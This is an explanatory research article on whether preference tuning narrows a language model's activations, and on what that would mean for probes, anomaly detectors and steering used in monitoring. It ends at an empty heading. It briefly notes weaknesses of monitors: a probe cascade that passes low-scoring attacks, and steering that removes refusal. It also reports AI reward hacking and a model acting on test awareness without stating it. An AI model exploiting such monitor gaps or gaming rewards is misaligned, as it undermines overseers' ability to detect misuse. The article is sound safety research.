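# Does preference tuning shrink the diversity of a language model's activations, and what does that cost monitoring?

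## Preference tuning and the monitors that read activations

Preference tuning trains a language model on comparisons between answers to the same prompt. People, or a second model that imitates their judgements, choose the better answer, and the training makes the model more likely to give answers of that kind. The technique became widely known with ChatGPT in late 2022, and most chat assistants since then have gone through some form of it. Over roughly the same period, developers began to monitor their models' activations, the numbers a model computes while producing its output. Besides reading what the model writes, they run small detectors on these numbers to look for signs of misuse, cheating or error.

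Preference tuning pushes a model towards a particular sort of answer. A common worry is that it may also make the model's activations less varied, which might make the model easier to tamper with and harder to monitor.

### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a long list of numbers. In Llama 2 7B, a small model that Meta released in 2023, each list has 4,096 entries and passes through 32 layers. Each layer computes something from the lists and adds the result to them. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream, and its value at one layer and one token is an activation. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes activations in lay terms as the numbers between the words that go in and the words that come out.

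Each neuron in a model's feed-forward blocks adds one fixed vector to the activation, multiplied by how strongly the neuron fires at that moment (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*). We can therefore picture an activation as a point in a space of thousands of dimensions, and ask whether a concept such as flattery or danger corresponds to a direction in that space. The activations from many different texts form a cloud of points. The diversity of the activations is the spread of this cloud, which may fill many dimensions or lie close to a few. Researchers often express how many dimensions the cloud fills as an effective rank.

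### From base model to finished model

A language model is first trained to predict the next token of ordinary text, which produces a base model. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) compares how a base model and a further-trained model respond to the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Llama 3.1 405B names George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, online gambling law and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI built from that base model, gives the name and the dates of the two terms, then stops. All the training between the two models is called post-training.

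Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes first. It trains the model to reproduce example answers token by token, and mainly teaches the question-and-answer format. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that established this approach, used around 10,000 examples, while Tülu 3 used about a million.

Preference tuning rewards whole answers that a judge ranks above the alternatives. In the original method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect people's comparisons of answers and use them to train a reward model, a network that gives any answer a single score. The language model then generates many answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score only approximates what people want, so developers usually add a penalty for moving far from the starting model.

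Direct preference optimisation (DPO) gets rid of the separate reward model. It works on pairs of answers, one chosen (c) and one rejected (r), and minimises

loss = −log σ( β · [ (log π(c) − log π(r)) − (log π₀(c) − log π₀(r)) ] )

Here π is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, π₀ is the probability under a frozen copy from before the stage began, σ is the logistic function, and β sets the balance between following the preferences and staying near the frozen copy. The loss depends only on the gap between the chosen and rejected answers, and it falls as that gap grows beyond what it was in the frozen copy. Lambert points out that in practice the probabilities of both answers often fall, with the rejected one falling further, and that the freed probability may go to answers outside the training data. The loss has no term for activations, so any effect DPO has on them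 is a side effect that can only be found by experiment.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) rewards answers that pass an automatic check, such as a correct solution to a mathematics problem. It uses reinforcement learning, as RLHF does, but *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes it as replacing the learned reward model with a fixed rule. The reward doesn't depend on anyone's preferences, so RLVR counts as post-training but not as preference tuning.

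Not every model goes through these stages in this order. DeepSeek R1, the reasoning model that made RLVR popular, went through SFT, a long run of RLVR, and a second round of SFT, with preference rewards only in a final mixed round. Developers who train models for reasoning and agent work often skip preference tuning, according to *What Broke & Why* (2026). A finding about preference tuning therefore may not apply to every post-trained model of 2026.

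When a developer publishes only a base model and a finished chat model, a difference between them could come from SFT, preference tuning or anything else in between. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, avoided this problem by releasing a checkpoint after each of SFT, DPO and RLVR, at three model sizes. Researchers can therefore measure the model just before and just after DPO to see what that stage changed.

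### Four kinds of tool

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), in its *Technical primer* (2026), defines an AI system's monitorability as how well people can tell what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. The easiest way to tell is to read the model's outputs and written reasoning, but developers have become less confident that this will keep working. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and gives this as a reason that methods for inspecting activations have become more urgent.

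A steering direction is a vector that changes a model's behaviour when added to or removed from its activations. It is usually computed as a difference in means, by averaging the activations on texts that show some property and subtracting the average on texts that lack it. In *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, used this method on simple synthetic code examples to find a direction associated with reward hacking, which means collecting a reward without doing the task. An auditor can add a multiple of such a vector during generation to strengthen or weaken a suspected trait and see what changes. An attacker who has the weights can do the same. The best-known target is the refusal direction, which in many chat models partly controls whether the model declines a harmful request.

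A linear probe reads a model's activations without changing the model. It is a list of weights w, one for each entry of the activation x, and its score is the weighted sum w·x. Developers fit the weights on labelled examples, such as harmful and harmless prompts, and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Probes are cheap to run because the model has already computed the activations. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on a middle layer to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their best probes, which were more elaborate than a plain weighted sum, did about as well as a prompted language model at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. The probes had trouble with long inputs until the team redesigned them, and the improvements did little against attackers who adapt to the defence.

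Researchers usually report a probe's performance as AUC, the probability that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) warns that even a detector with an AUC of 0.998 may be responding to something that correlates with malicious content in the test data, rather than to the malicious content itself.

Developers fit anomaly detectors only to activations from normal use, so the detectors need no examples of harm, which makes them attractive for dangers that nobody has thought to label, such as a hidden trigger planted in the training data. In the simplest case, developers compute the average activation and the spread along every direction, and the detector flags any input whose activation is unusually far from the average relative to that spread. Unlike a probe, which needs one good direction, an anomaly detector depends closely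 on the shape of the whole distribution.

An uncertainty measure estimates how likely an answer is to be wrong. It can use the probabilities the model gives its own tokens, or it can sample the same prompt several times and check whether the answers agree. Neither method needs the activations. In *Detection Without Correction* (2026), the simpler measure, the model's output confidence, caught false statements at least as well as activation probes in every model above 410 million parameters. Probes kept an advantage when a system had to raise a flag before the model produced its first token.

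The large laboratories already use such tools. Google DeepMind runs misuse probes in user-facing versions of Gemini. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as "Layer 0" of the company's internal monitoring, ahead of a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, automated investigation and a human response. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a test of a linear probe on Claude Sonnet 4 as a first stage before separate classifiers. The probe's mistakes overlapped less with the classifiers' mistakes than two classifiers' mistakes overlapped with each other.

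Anthropic also reads activations when it audits a model before release. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that translates activations into sentences. In the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool turned up cases where the model treated a situation as a test without writing that it did. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes Anthropic's figure for the later Claude Mythos 5.2, where internal readouts connected the model's awareness of being tested to a concrete choice it made in 43% of audit transcripts.

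A probe that gets worse can let attacks through even when a language model backs it up. Kramár and colleagues recommend a cascade in which the probe scores each request against two thresholds. The system treats a request as an attack if it scores above the upper threshold, lets it through if it scores below the lower one, and sends it to a language model for a second opinion if it scores in between. Only about 8% of cases needed the second opinion, and the combination made fewer errors than either the probe or the language model alone, though the error bars were wide. But the language model never examines requests that score below the lower threshold, so any attack the probe scores that low gets through.

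### An early comparison of base and chat

Further training can spoil a probe in two ways. It can remove the information the probe relied on, or it can move that information to another direction, in which case a developer only has to refit the probe. Nina Rimsky's *Comparing representation vectors between llama 2 base and chat* (2023) is an early experiment on the second possibility. She took multiple-choice questions about behaviours such as sycophancy, agreeableness, survival instinct and power-seeking, and ran each question through the model twice, once with the answer that shows the behaviour and once with the answer that doesn't. She averaged the differences in the residual stream at the answer token to get one vector per behaviour and layer. She did this for Llama 2 7B and its chat version, and compared the two sets of vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the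 same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

The similarity between the base and chat vectors was close to 1 in the earliest layers, then fell, and for some behaviours it rose again to about 0.9 around layer 11. That is an angle of about 26 degrees, which is small in a space where two random directions are almost always nearly perpendicular. Around the same layer, though, two-dimensional projections showed the base and chat vectors beginning to diverge. From there on, the vectors also changed more smoothly from one layer to the next, which led Rimsky to guess that by this depth the model has extracted what it needs to represent an abstract concept.

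She called the post a rough writeup of one day's experiment, and it should be weighed as one. The chat model had been through SFT as well as RLHF, so the differences can't be attributed to preference tuning alone. More importantly for the question of diversity, cosine similarity compares directions and ignores spread. The chat model's activations could be much less spread out than the base model's while its sycophancy vector pointed in almost the same direction.

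### The argument in four premises

Set out in steps, the worry runs as follows.

1. Preference tuning narrows the activations: across a varied set of prompts, they occupy fewer dimensions afterwards than before.
2. Narrow activations make steering directions easier to find, including directions that switch off refusal or bring out harmful behaviour.
3. Narrow activations leave probes and anomaly detectors less to read, so both miss more.
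4. The same narrowing makes the model's outputs more uniform and its confidence a poor guide to whether it is right.

The other premises depend only partly on the first. Outputs might become uniform while the activations keep their full spread, because the last step, which turns activations into token probabilities, can by itself concentrate probability on fewer tokens. Repetitive answers alone therefore don't show that the activations have narrowed.

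The effect of preference tuning on probes depends heavily on which dimensions of the activations shrink. If tuning flattens the direction that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones, no choice of probe weights will recover the difference, but the two groups may separate more cleanly than before if it flattens all the other directions instead. Tuning could also help or hurt anomaly detectors. When normal activations vary less, any given deviation is larger relative to that variation, unless tuning also moves the activations of abnormal inputs closer to the normal ones.

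The second and third premises are also in some tension. The difference in means that an attacker adds to the activations can also serve as the weights of a linear probe, so a model that represents harmfulness along one direction should be easy both to steer and to monitor. But in *Detection Without Correction*, steering did not correct the models' errors in any of the seven models tested, although probes could detect them, so the two premises need separate tests.

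## How the diversity of activations is measured

Researchers measure the diversity of a model's activations by estimating how many dimensions they fill, giving more weight to directions along which the activations vary more. Without this weighting, the count would be nearly the same before and after preference tuning, because a large set of texts produces at least slight variation in nearly every direction. For a model whose activations have 4,096 entries, it would be near 4,096 both times. Researchers use several weighted counts, which can give opposite results about whether the same model's activations have narrowed or widened.

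### From a cloud of points to a list of variances

The usual procedure is to run N texts through the model, take activations at one layer, and stack them as the rows of a matrix H with d columns. Subtracting the average activation μ from every row (centring) gives the covariance matrix

C = (H − μ)ᵀ(H − μ) / (N − 1)

The eigenvectors of C are directions at right angles to one another. The first points along the widest part of the cloud, the next along the widest part that remains, and so on. The eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … ≥ λ_d are the variances along these directions, and the whole list is the spectrum. Each direction's share of the variance is pᵢ = λᵢ / Σλ. Three soft counts follow from the spectrum:

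- effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ), the exponential of the entropy of the shares
- participation ratio = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²
- stable rank = Σλᵢ / λ₁

*Stable Rank and Intrinsic Dimension of Real and Complex Matrices* (Ipsen and Saibaba, 2024) defines the stable rank of any matrix as the sum of its squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. For centred activations, this equals the formula above.

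Suppose a cloud of activations has variance 4 along one direction and 1 along each of four others. The first direction holds half the total variance and the others hold an eighth each, so the entropy is ½ ln 2 + ½ ln 8 = 2 ln 2, and the effective rank is 4. The participation ratio is 8² / (16 + 4) = 3.2, and the stable rank is 8 / 4 = 2. If the five variances were equal, all three measures would be 5. The last column of the table adds a hundred directions to the first cloud, each with variance 0.01. Together these account for a ninth of the new total variance.

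| Measure | Variances 4, 1, 1, 1, 1 | Five equal variances | 4, 1, 1, 1, 1 and a hundred of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective rank | 4 | 5 | 8.1 |
| Participation ratio | 3.2 | 5 | 4.0 |
| Stable rank | 2 | 5 | 2.25 |

The faint directions double the effective rank but barely change the stable rank. Effective rank is sensitive to the weak directions in the tail of the spectrum. Participation ratio depends mostly on the strongest directions, and stable rank depends on them even more, because it compares the total variance with the variance along the single strongest direction. *Representation Collapse in Sequential Post-Training of Large Language Models* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports both effective rank and participation ratio for this reason.

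A fourth measure, the decay rate α, describes how quickly the variances fall off. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) found in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* that the spectra of language models follow a power law, in which λᵢ is proportional to i^(−α). If α is 1, the tenth direction has a tenth of the variance of the widest one, and if α is 2, it has a hundredth. A larger α means a narrower cloud. Unlike effective rank, α doesn't grow with the number of entries d.

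The name RankMe covers two formulas. Li and colleagues use it for the effective rank defined above. The original, which Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues (2022) introduced for image models in *RankMe*, computes the entropy from the singular values of the uncentred matrix. For centred data, singular values are proportional to the square roots of the variances, so a dominant direction lowers the score less. The cloud with variances 4, 1, 1, 1, 1 scores about 4.8 instead of 4. Wang (2026), in *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade*, measured a middle layer of Qwen3-0.6B, a small model with 1,024 entries per activation, and got an effective rank of 1.06 and an original RankMe of 120 from the same activations.

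### Anisotropy and CKA

Anisotropy is the average cosine similarity between pairs of activations:

anisotropy = average over all pairs i ≠ j of (zᵢ · zⱼ) / (|zᵢ| |zⱼ|)

Anisotropy is close to 1 when all the activations point almost the same way. Wang shows that if every activation has squared length d, anisotropy equals 1 − (total variance)/d. It therefore depends on how far the cloud's centre lies from the origin. A high value doesn't show that the cloud is narrow, because a round cloud and a flat one can have the same anisotropy. Liu and colleagues compute anisotropy before and after centring to distinguish a shift of the centre from a change of shape.

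CKA, short for centred kernel alignment, compares two models on the same texts. With A and B as their centred activation matrices,

CKA = ‖AᵀB‖² / (‖AᵀA‖ · ‖BᵀB‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. CKA is 1 when one cloud is a rotated or uniformly resized copy of the other. A CKA of 1 therefore doesn't guarantee that a probe fitted to the base model still works on the tuned one. Stretching a cloud with five equal variances until they are 4, 1, 1, 1, 1 lowers the CKA between the old and new clouds to 0.8. Undoing the stretch also gives 0.8, so CKA can show that tuning changed the cloud but not whether the cloud became narrower or wider.

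### Four meanings of "compression"

Papers use "compression" and "collapse" for at least four changes: a narrower overall spectrum, one concept carried by fewer directions, a low-rank weight update, and less varied outputs. Any one can happen without the others.

Suppose activations have a variance of 4 along each of five directions, and training halves the activations along four of them. The variances become 4, 1, 1, 1 and 1, and the effective rank falls from 5 to 4. This change isn't low-rank, because it acts on four of the five directions. If the output layer doubles its weights on those four directions, every token probability stays the same. A concept that was spread over two directions is still spread over two.

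Suppose a model signals danger along three perpendicular directions, one each for requests about drugs, fraud and hacking. If the three signals are equally long, the matrix formed by stacking them has a stable rank of 3. If training makes them all point in the same direction, the stable rank drops to 1. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) applies this measure to refusal signals. The drop hardly changes the overall spectrum when dangerous requests are a tiny part of the texts. The model can still word its answers in as many ways as before, and the weight update that causes the drop can have any rank.

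A low-rank weight update can even increase the diversity of activations, as measured by effective rank. Suppose the activations have variances of 4, 1, 1, 1 and 1 along five directions, and an update halves them along the widest one. The update has rank one, the lowest possible, but it makes the variances equal and raises the effective rank from 4 to 5. If the output layer doesn't use that direction, the outputs stay the same. In *GRRR*, Qi, Tang and Zhu (2026) measured the updates in real training chains. In OLMo-2-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, the DPO update had an average stable rank of about 20, while the stable rank of the weights went from 140.6 to 140.5. Across all the chains, the updates' stable ranks ranged from 6.6 to 382, so post-training updates are not low-rank in general. These figures also describe weights, not activations. The model has seven weight matrices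 in every layer, and small changes to all of them can add up to a change in many directions of the residual stream.

Developers can make a model's outputs less varied without any training by lowering the sampling temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the model favours its most likely tokens. This does not change the weights or the activations on any given text.

### What can fake a result

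If activations aren't centred first, a shift in their mean can look like narrowing. For example, a cloud centred on the origin with a variance of 1 along each of five axes has an effective rank of 5. Moving the whole cloud a distance of √3 along one axis doesn't change its shape, so its effective rank is still 5. Without centring, though, the calculation counts the shift as variance. The five variances become 4, 1, 1, 1 and 1, and the effective rank falls to 4. Centring also changed the conclusion when Wang fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B with too high a learning rate. The centred version of RankMe fell in all three runs, but the original uncentred version rose in two.

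The choice of layer matters as much. The effective rank of 1.06 in the middle of Qwen3-0.6B came from an ordinary pretrained model that nobody had tuned or damaged. A single direction accounted for 99.5% of the variance there because of massive activations, a few extremely large values that many language models produce. An effective rank that close to 1, the minimum, couldn't reveal any further narrowing. When Wang scaled every activation to the same length, the middle layer's effective rank rose to 309, while the last layer's stayed at about 192. The middle layer is therefore far narrower than the last layer on raw activations but wider on scaled ones. *ShiftRAG* (2026) also found lower effective ranks in the late layers of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. A middle layer of one model therefore can't serve as the baseline for the last layer of another.

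The choice of texts and token positions determines which activations are measured. Li and colleagues ran 15,000 web texts and kept only the last token's activation from each, at the last layer. Wang kept the activations for every token of 256 instruction-and-answer texts, about 31,000 in total. Both choices are valid, but the resulting ranks aren't comparable. If each model reads its own answers and tuning has made those answers more alike, the activations will look less diverse simply because the input is more repetitive. Liu and colleagues avoid this in their main measurements by running the same 12,000 prompts and reference answers through every checkpoint. They also measure prompts, early and late parts of answers, written reasoning and refusals separately, since tuning might reduce diversity in one of these but not the others.

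Chat templates raise a similar difficulty. A chat model normally receives each prompt wrapped in special markers that show where the user's turn begins and ends, whereas a base model usually gets plain text. If a researcher measures activations at the last token, the chat model's may all come from the same closing marker, while the base model's come from thousands of different words. Some of the difference in diversity then comes from the template. The simplest way to remove this effect is to give both models identical input, but whichever format is used will be unusual for one of them. Testing both models with both formats would show how much the format affects the result.

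Small samples make clouds look narrower than they are. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, show that for P inputs and Q sampled neurons, the usual estimate of the participation ratio roughly satisfies

1 / estimate ≈ 1/P + 1/Q + 1 / true value

provided that the activations have similar lengths and all three numbers are large. Language-model researchers can read every entry of an activation, so the Q term drops out. With 200 prompts, a true participation ratio of 200 comes out as about 100, and a true value of 100 comes out as about 67. A tuned model that had lost half its dimensions would appear to have lost only a third. With 15,000 prompts the same two values come out as roughly 197 and 99. Chun and colleagues also give a corrected estimator for small samples.

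Some results hold despite these problems. Li and colleagues repeated their measurements with different layers, datasets, sample sizes and text lengths for models still in pretraining, and the effective rank fell and rose in the same pattern each time.

### High variance is not the same as useful information

Even a correct measurement of spread isn't enough to tell how much a monitor could read from a model's activations. Li and colleagues tested this on SciQ, a set of science exam questions with four answer options each. They measured a model's accuracy after removing the ten highest-variance directions from its activations, and again after keeping only those ten. OLMo-2-7B scored 0.970 when intact, 0.966 without the top ten directions, and 0.155 with only those ten, which is below the 0.25 expected from guessing. Keeping only the top fifty raised the score to 0.308, while removing those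 fifty left it at 0.970.

The other five models gave similar results. Removing the top ten or fifty directions never changed accuracy by more than about 0.011, and in a few cases accuracy rose slightly. The directions with the most variance are therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for this task. The experiment provides less evidence about where the useful information is. Ten directions are a tiny fraction of the thousands in the model, and ten chosen at random might have done just as badly. The top directions may also carry information that the model stores elsewhere too, in which case removing them would not lower accuracy.

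The link between effective rank and performance also varies across settings. Among the image models that Garrido and colleagues studied, higher effective rank generally went with better classification, but they warn against using it to compare models trained by different methods. Li and colleagues found that SciQ accuracy rose as effective rank fell during language-model pretraining, with correlations between −0.62 and −0.89 in six models. When Wang damaged a model by training it repeatedly on eight examples, its effective rank rose to nearly twice that of a healthy run. Effective rank also counts only straight directions, while activations can lie along a thin, curved surface that bends through many of them. *IdEst* (2026) found that effective rank rose during training while the dimension of the curved surface fell.

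A lower rank need not make a linear probe any worse. Ipsen and Saibaba show that multiplying a matrix by an invertible one can raise its stable rank to the maximum or lower it towards the minimum. An invertible change can be undone, so a developer could adjust the probe's weights to recover the same scores, as long as noise doesn't obscure the shrunken directions. Tuning could also erase the one direction a probe depends on while barely changing the rank. If that direction held one ten-thousandth of the variance, the effective rank would change by no more than about 0.1%.

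## Whether preference tuning shrinks the activation space

In the most direct measurement so far, direct preference optimisation (DPO) widened one model's activation space instead of shrinking it. Li and colleagues followed the model through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The effective rank of its activations rose during the first two stages and fell only during the third. Liu and colleagues report that post-training narrows activations, but their figures come from models trained on example answers, not on preferences.

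### Three stages of one model

Li and colleagues studied Tülu 3.1, an 8-billion-parameter chat model that the Allen Institute for AI built from Llama-3.1-8B. They reran the published SFT and DPO recipes to collect checkpoints partway through each stage. Effective rank, measured on web texts at the last token and last layer, rose steadily during SFT and DPO, then fell steadily during RLVR. The decay rate α fell during DPO, which also indicates that the activations spread more evenly across directions. They plot these changes but don't tabulate them, so the size of each change is less clear than its direction.

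They explain the rise under DPO by the form of its loss. Let s(c) = β(log π(c) − log π₀(c)) for the chosen answer, and let s(r) be the same quantity for the rejected one. The DPO loss is then

loss = −log σ(s(c) − s(r)) = −log [ exp s(c) / (exp s(c) + exp s(r)) ]

The right-hand side is a contrastive loss with one negative example. Researchers use such losses to train image models to tell matching pairs of pictures from non-matching ones. Earlier studies found that the activations of these models spread over more dimensions during training, as the network learns more features that separate the pairs.

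The algebra is exact, but the analogy to image models is looser because their contrastive losses usually compare the activations themselves, whereas DPO compares the probabilities of whole answers. A language model could widen the gap between two answers' probabilities using a single activation direction it already has. Effective rank also rose during SFT, which has no rejected answers, so contrast can't fully explain the increase.

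For SFT, Li and colleagues suggest that the extra dimensions help the model memorise its training examples but make it less robust on unfamiliar data. To test this, they fine-tuned versions of OLMo-2-1B from different points in its pretraining on Anthropic's dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness. Versions with more pretraining had a lower loss on held-out dialogues of the same kind, but a higher loss on a different set of instructions. The experiment varied the length of pretraining, not the rank, so it is weak evidence of a link between rank and memorisation. Li and colleagues describe no equivalent test for DPO.

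The fall in rank under RLVR came with a change in problem-solving on AMC-23, a set of competition mathematics problems. After 2,400 steps of RLVR, the model was more likely than its post-DPO starting point to get at least one correct answer in 16 attempts, but less likely to in 256. These estimates are based on 512 sampled answers per problem.

To see how this can happen, suppose one model solves 60% of problems on nearly every attempt and never solves the rest, while another can solve 90% of problems but succeeds on each only once in twenty attempts. With 16 attempts per problem, the first model solves 60% and the second about 50%. With 256, the first still solves 60% and the second solves 90%. Li and colleagues interpret their result as a sign that a higher effective rank helps a model search for solutions. But they describe their findings as primarily correlational, and RLVR could have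 narrowed the activations and the range of solutions separately.

The larger limitation is that the post-training result comes from a single training chain. Its DPO stage used its own data and followed a particular SFT stage, so the rise in rank could come from the DPO loss, the preference data or more training. The measurement also doesn't cover the activations that monitors usually use, such as the middle-layer activations in Google DeepMind's misuse probes. Researchers could repeat the measurement on the published Tülu 3 checkpoints, with larger models, middle layers and chat prompts, without training anything.

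### Narrowing across a series of fine-tunings

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on one kind of data after another using LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small low-rank addition to them. They divided the effective rank by the number of entries in an activation, so the result is at most 1.

| Checkpoint | Normalised effective rank | Score on a new task |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.74 | 71.0 |
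| After general SFT | 0.71 | 69.4 |
| After mathematics SFT | 0.66 | 66.8 |
| After code SFT | 0.63 | 64.9 |
| After safety SFT | 0.58 | 60.7 |
| After a short return to general instructions | 0.64 | 65.2 |

The last column shows how well each checkpoint learned an unfamiliar task from a small, fixed amount of training. As the model's activations narrowed, it learned the task less well. A short return to training on general instructions partly reversed both changes.

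None of these stages is preference tuning, but a separate sequence ended with DPO, after general SFT and SFT on long written reasoning. Liu and colleagues state that preference optimisation increases anisotropy because it increases the margin between preferred and rejected answers. They support this with a heatmap but give no comparable numbers, and they acknowledge that DPO is only a proxy for the RLHF used in production. Anisotropy can also rise when the centre of the activations shifts, without any loss of dimensions.

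These ranks are much higher than other measurements suggest. Activations in Qwen2.5-1.5B have 1,536 entries, so a value of 0.74 means about 1,140 dimensions. Wang measured Qwen3-0.6B, a smaller model from the same developer, and found 0.19 of the maximum in the last layer and 0.001 in a middle layer. Scaling every activation to the same length raises the middle layer only to 0.30. A power-law spectrum with α = 1 would give about 0.15 for a model with 1,536 dimensions. Reaching 0.74 would require α near 0.5, which means the hundredth direction would still have a tenth of the variance of the first.

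Very large activation values make the discrepancy harder to explain. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) found that a few coordinates with very large values dominate comparisons of raw activations, including in Qwen2.5 models. The formula Liu and colleagues give centres the activations but doesn't rescale them. If one direction held half the variance, the normalised effective rank couldn't exceed about 0.05. A value of 0.74 requires every direction to hold less than about 8% of the variance. The figures could still be right if the measured tokens and layers contained no such extreme values.

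A smaller problem is that Liu and colleagues say the score on the most recently trained task rises at every stage, but their table shows it falling from 67.5 to 66.9 after code training. The table also gives single values without showing how much they vary between runs.

These doubts are more about how large the ranks are than about whether they rose or fell. Repeated fine-tuning on narrow data may well narrow a model's activations, and Liu and colleagues limit their conclusion to certain training sequences. But their study gives no reason to think that DPO lowers effective rank.

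### Other measurements before and after training

A second kind of measurement also shows activations becoming more diverse during SFT. *Characterizing Truthfulness in Large Language Model Generations with Local Intrinsic Dimension* (2024) used the distances between neighbouring activations to estimate how many directions the activations vary in around a given point. The estimate grew overall during instruction tuning, but dipped at checkpoints where accuracy on two question-answering datasets also dipped.

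The choice of prompts can produce the opposite pattern. *The representation landscape of few-shot learning and fine-tuning in large language models* (2024) estimated intrinsic dimension at the last token of multiple-choice prompts in six Llama and Mistral models. It compared fine-tuned models with models given worked examples in the prompt. From the middle layers onwards, the dimension tended to be lower in setups whose last layers grouped activations most clearly by answer letter. A model about to output one of a few letters has little to represent at that point, so a low dimension there needn't carry over to open-ended text. Adding examples to the prompt also changed the dimension without changing the weights.

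There is much less evidence about proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the reinforcement-learning algorithm used in the original form of RLHF. Nobody appears to have published the effective rank of a model's activations before and after PPO on a reward learned from human preferences. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry* (2025) comes closest. It compares DeepSeek-Math, Mistral and distilled Qwen models before and after reinforcement learning. Signals between model components became stronger, and their patterns became more varied. This result counts against a general narrowing, but it doesn't measure how many dimensions the residual stream uses. The tests included mathematics problems but not ordinary conversation.

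*Are PPO-ed Language Models Hackable?* (2024) describes a model trained with PPO to write text with positive sentiment. Negative concepts became weaker in the residual stream at layers throughout the model, although some individual vectors associated with negativity became more active. This doesn't show whether the overall spread of the activations grew or shrank. One reason for such gaps, according to *Capsule Lens* (2026), is that almost all research on how SFT and reinforcement learning work has studied changes in outputs, not in the representation space.

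### How far reinforcement learning moves a model

Reinforcement learning often changes few of a model's weights. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared public checkpoints from before and after training, and counted a weight as unchanged if it moved by no more than 0.00001. They class DPO as reinforcement learning.

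| Training | Model | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | Tülu 3 8B | 81.4% |
| DPO | Tülu 3 70B | 95.2% |
| PPO | Mistral 7B, for mathematics | 80.8% |
| RLVR | DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 86.0% |
| SFT | Several models | 6–15% |

The changed weights were spread across nearly all the weight matrices. Mukherjee and colleagues then repeated a DPO run, training only the weights that had changed the first time. In the resulting model, 94% of the weights matched those of the full run, and all of them matched when the tolerance was ten times looser. Mukherjee and colleagues think so few weights changed mainly because the training text was close to what the model already produces. DPO can meet this condition if it follows SFT on similar data.

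Part of the effect comes from how computers store the weights. The usual 16-bit format, bfloat16, keeps so few digits that a weight near 0.01 changes only when a training step moves it by more than about 0.00003. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) concludes that this rounding amplifies the apparent sparsity of RLVR updates but doesn't cause the underlying tendency to favour some weights over others. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) found that the proportion of unchanged weights fell as PPO training continued.

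Changing few weights doesn't necessarily mean that the spread of activations changes little or narrows. The DPO stage of Tülu 3 8B left 81.4% of the weights unchanged, yet Li and colleagues saw effective rank rise in essentially the same stage.

In a preliminary experiment, Tsatsos ran 450 safe and unsafe prompts through base models and two kinds of models trained from them. Some were trained by reinforcement learning alone, and others were distilled from DeepSeek-R1 through SFT on about 800,000 examples produced with it. For each prompt, he measured the cosine similarity between the base model's activation and the trained model's.

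| Training after the base model | Average cosine with the base model |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 0.9998 or higher |
| Distillation | 0.79–0.96 |

Reinforcement learning moved the activations by only 0.6% to 1.8% of their length. The informative part of the activation could still have changed more. If a few huge, nearly constant entries made up 99% of an activation's squared length, an overall shift of 1.8% could be a shift of 18% in everything else. However, the direction separating safe from unsafe prompts also barely moved, with a cosine of at least 0.999. This makes a large change in the informative part less likely, because the direction is a difference between two averages and constant entries cancel out of it.

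These checkpoints came from SimpleRL-Zoo, a project that applied reinforcement learning, not preference tuning, directly to base models. Tsatsos warns that they show nothing about reinforcement learning in general, and that he recorded this run less fully than his main experiment. Still, the result shows that reinforcement learning can leave a model's activations on a given set of prompts almost unchanged. Li and colleagues found a fall in rank, and the two results are consistent only if the size of the effect varies between training runs or kinds of text.

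Two other studies suggest that reinforcement learning tends to preserve the existing organisation of activations more than SFT does. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) compared the internal features of trained models with those of their starting models. SFT added many new features and dropped many old ones, while reinforcement learning kept most of the old ones. In *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) identified small sets of neurons associated with repetition and sycophancy, and the low-dimensional space in which their activity mostly varied. SFT moved this space substantially. Training on rewards mostly kept it, but changed how often the activity fell in different parts of it and how strongly those parts affected the output. Activations can spread out or bunch together inside an unchanged space, so neither study establishes how effective rank changes.

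### Why a low-rank change need not narrow the activations

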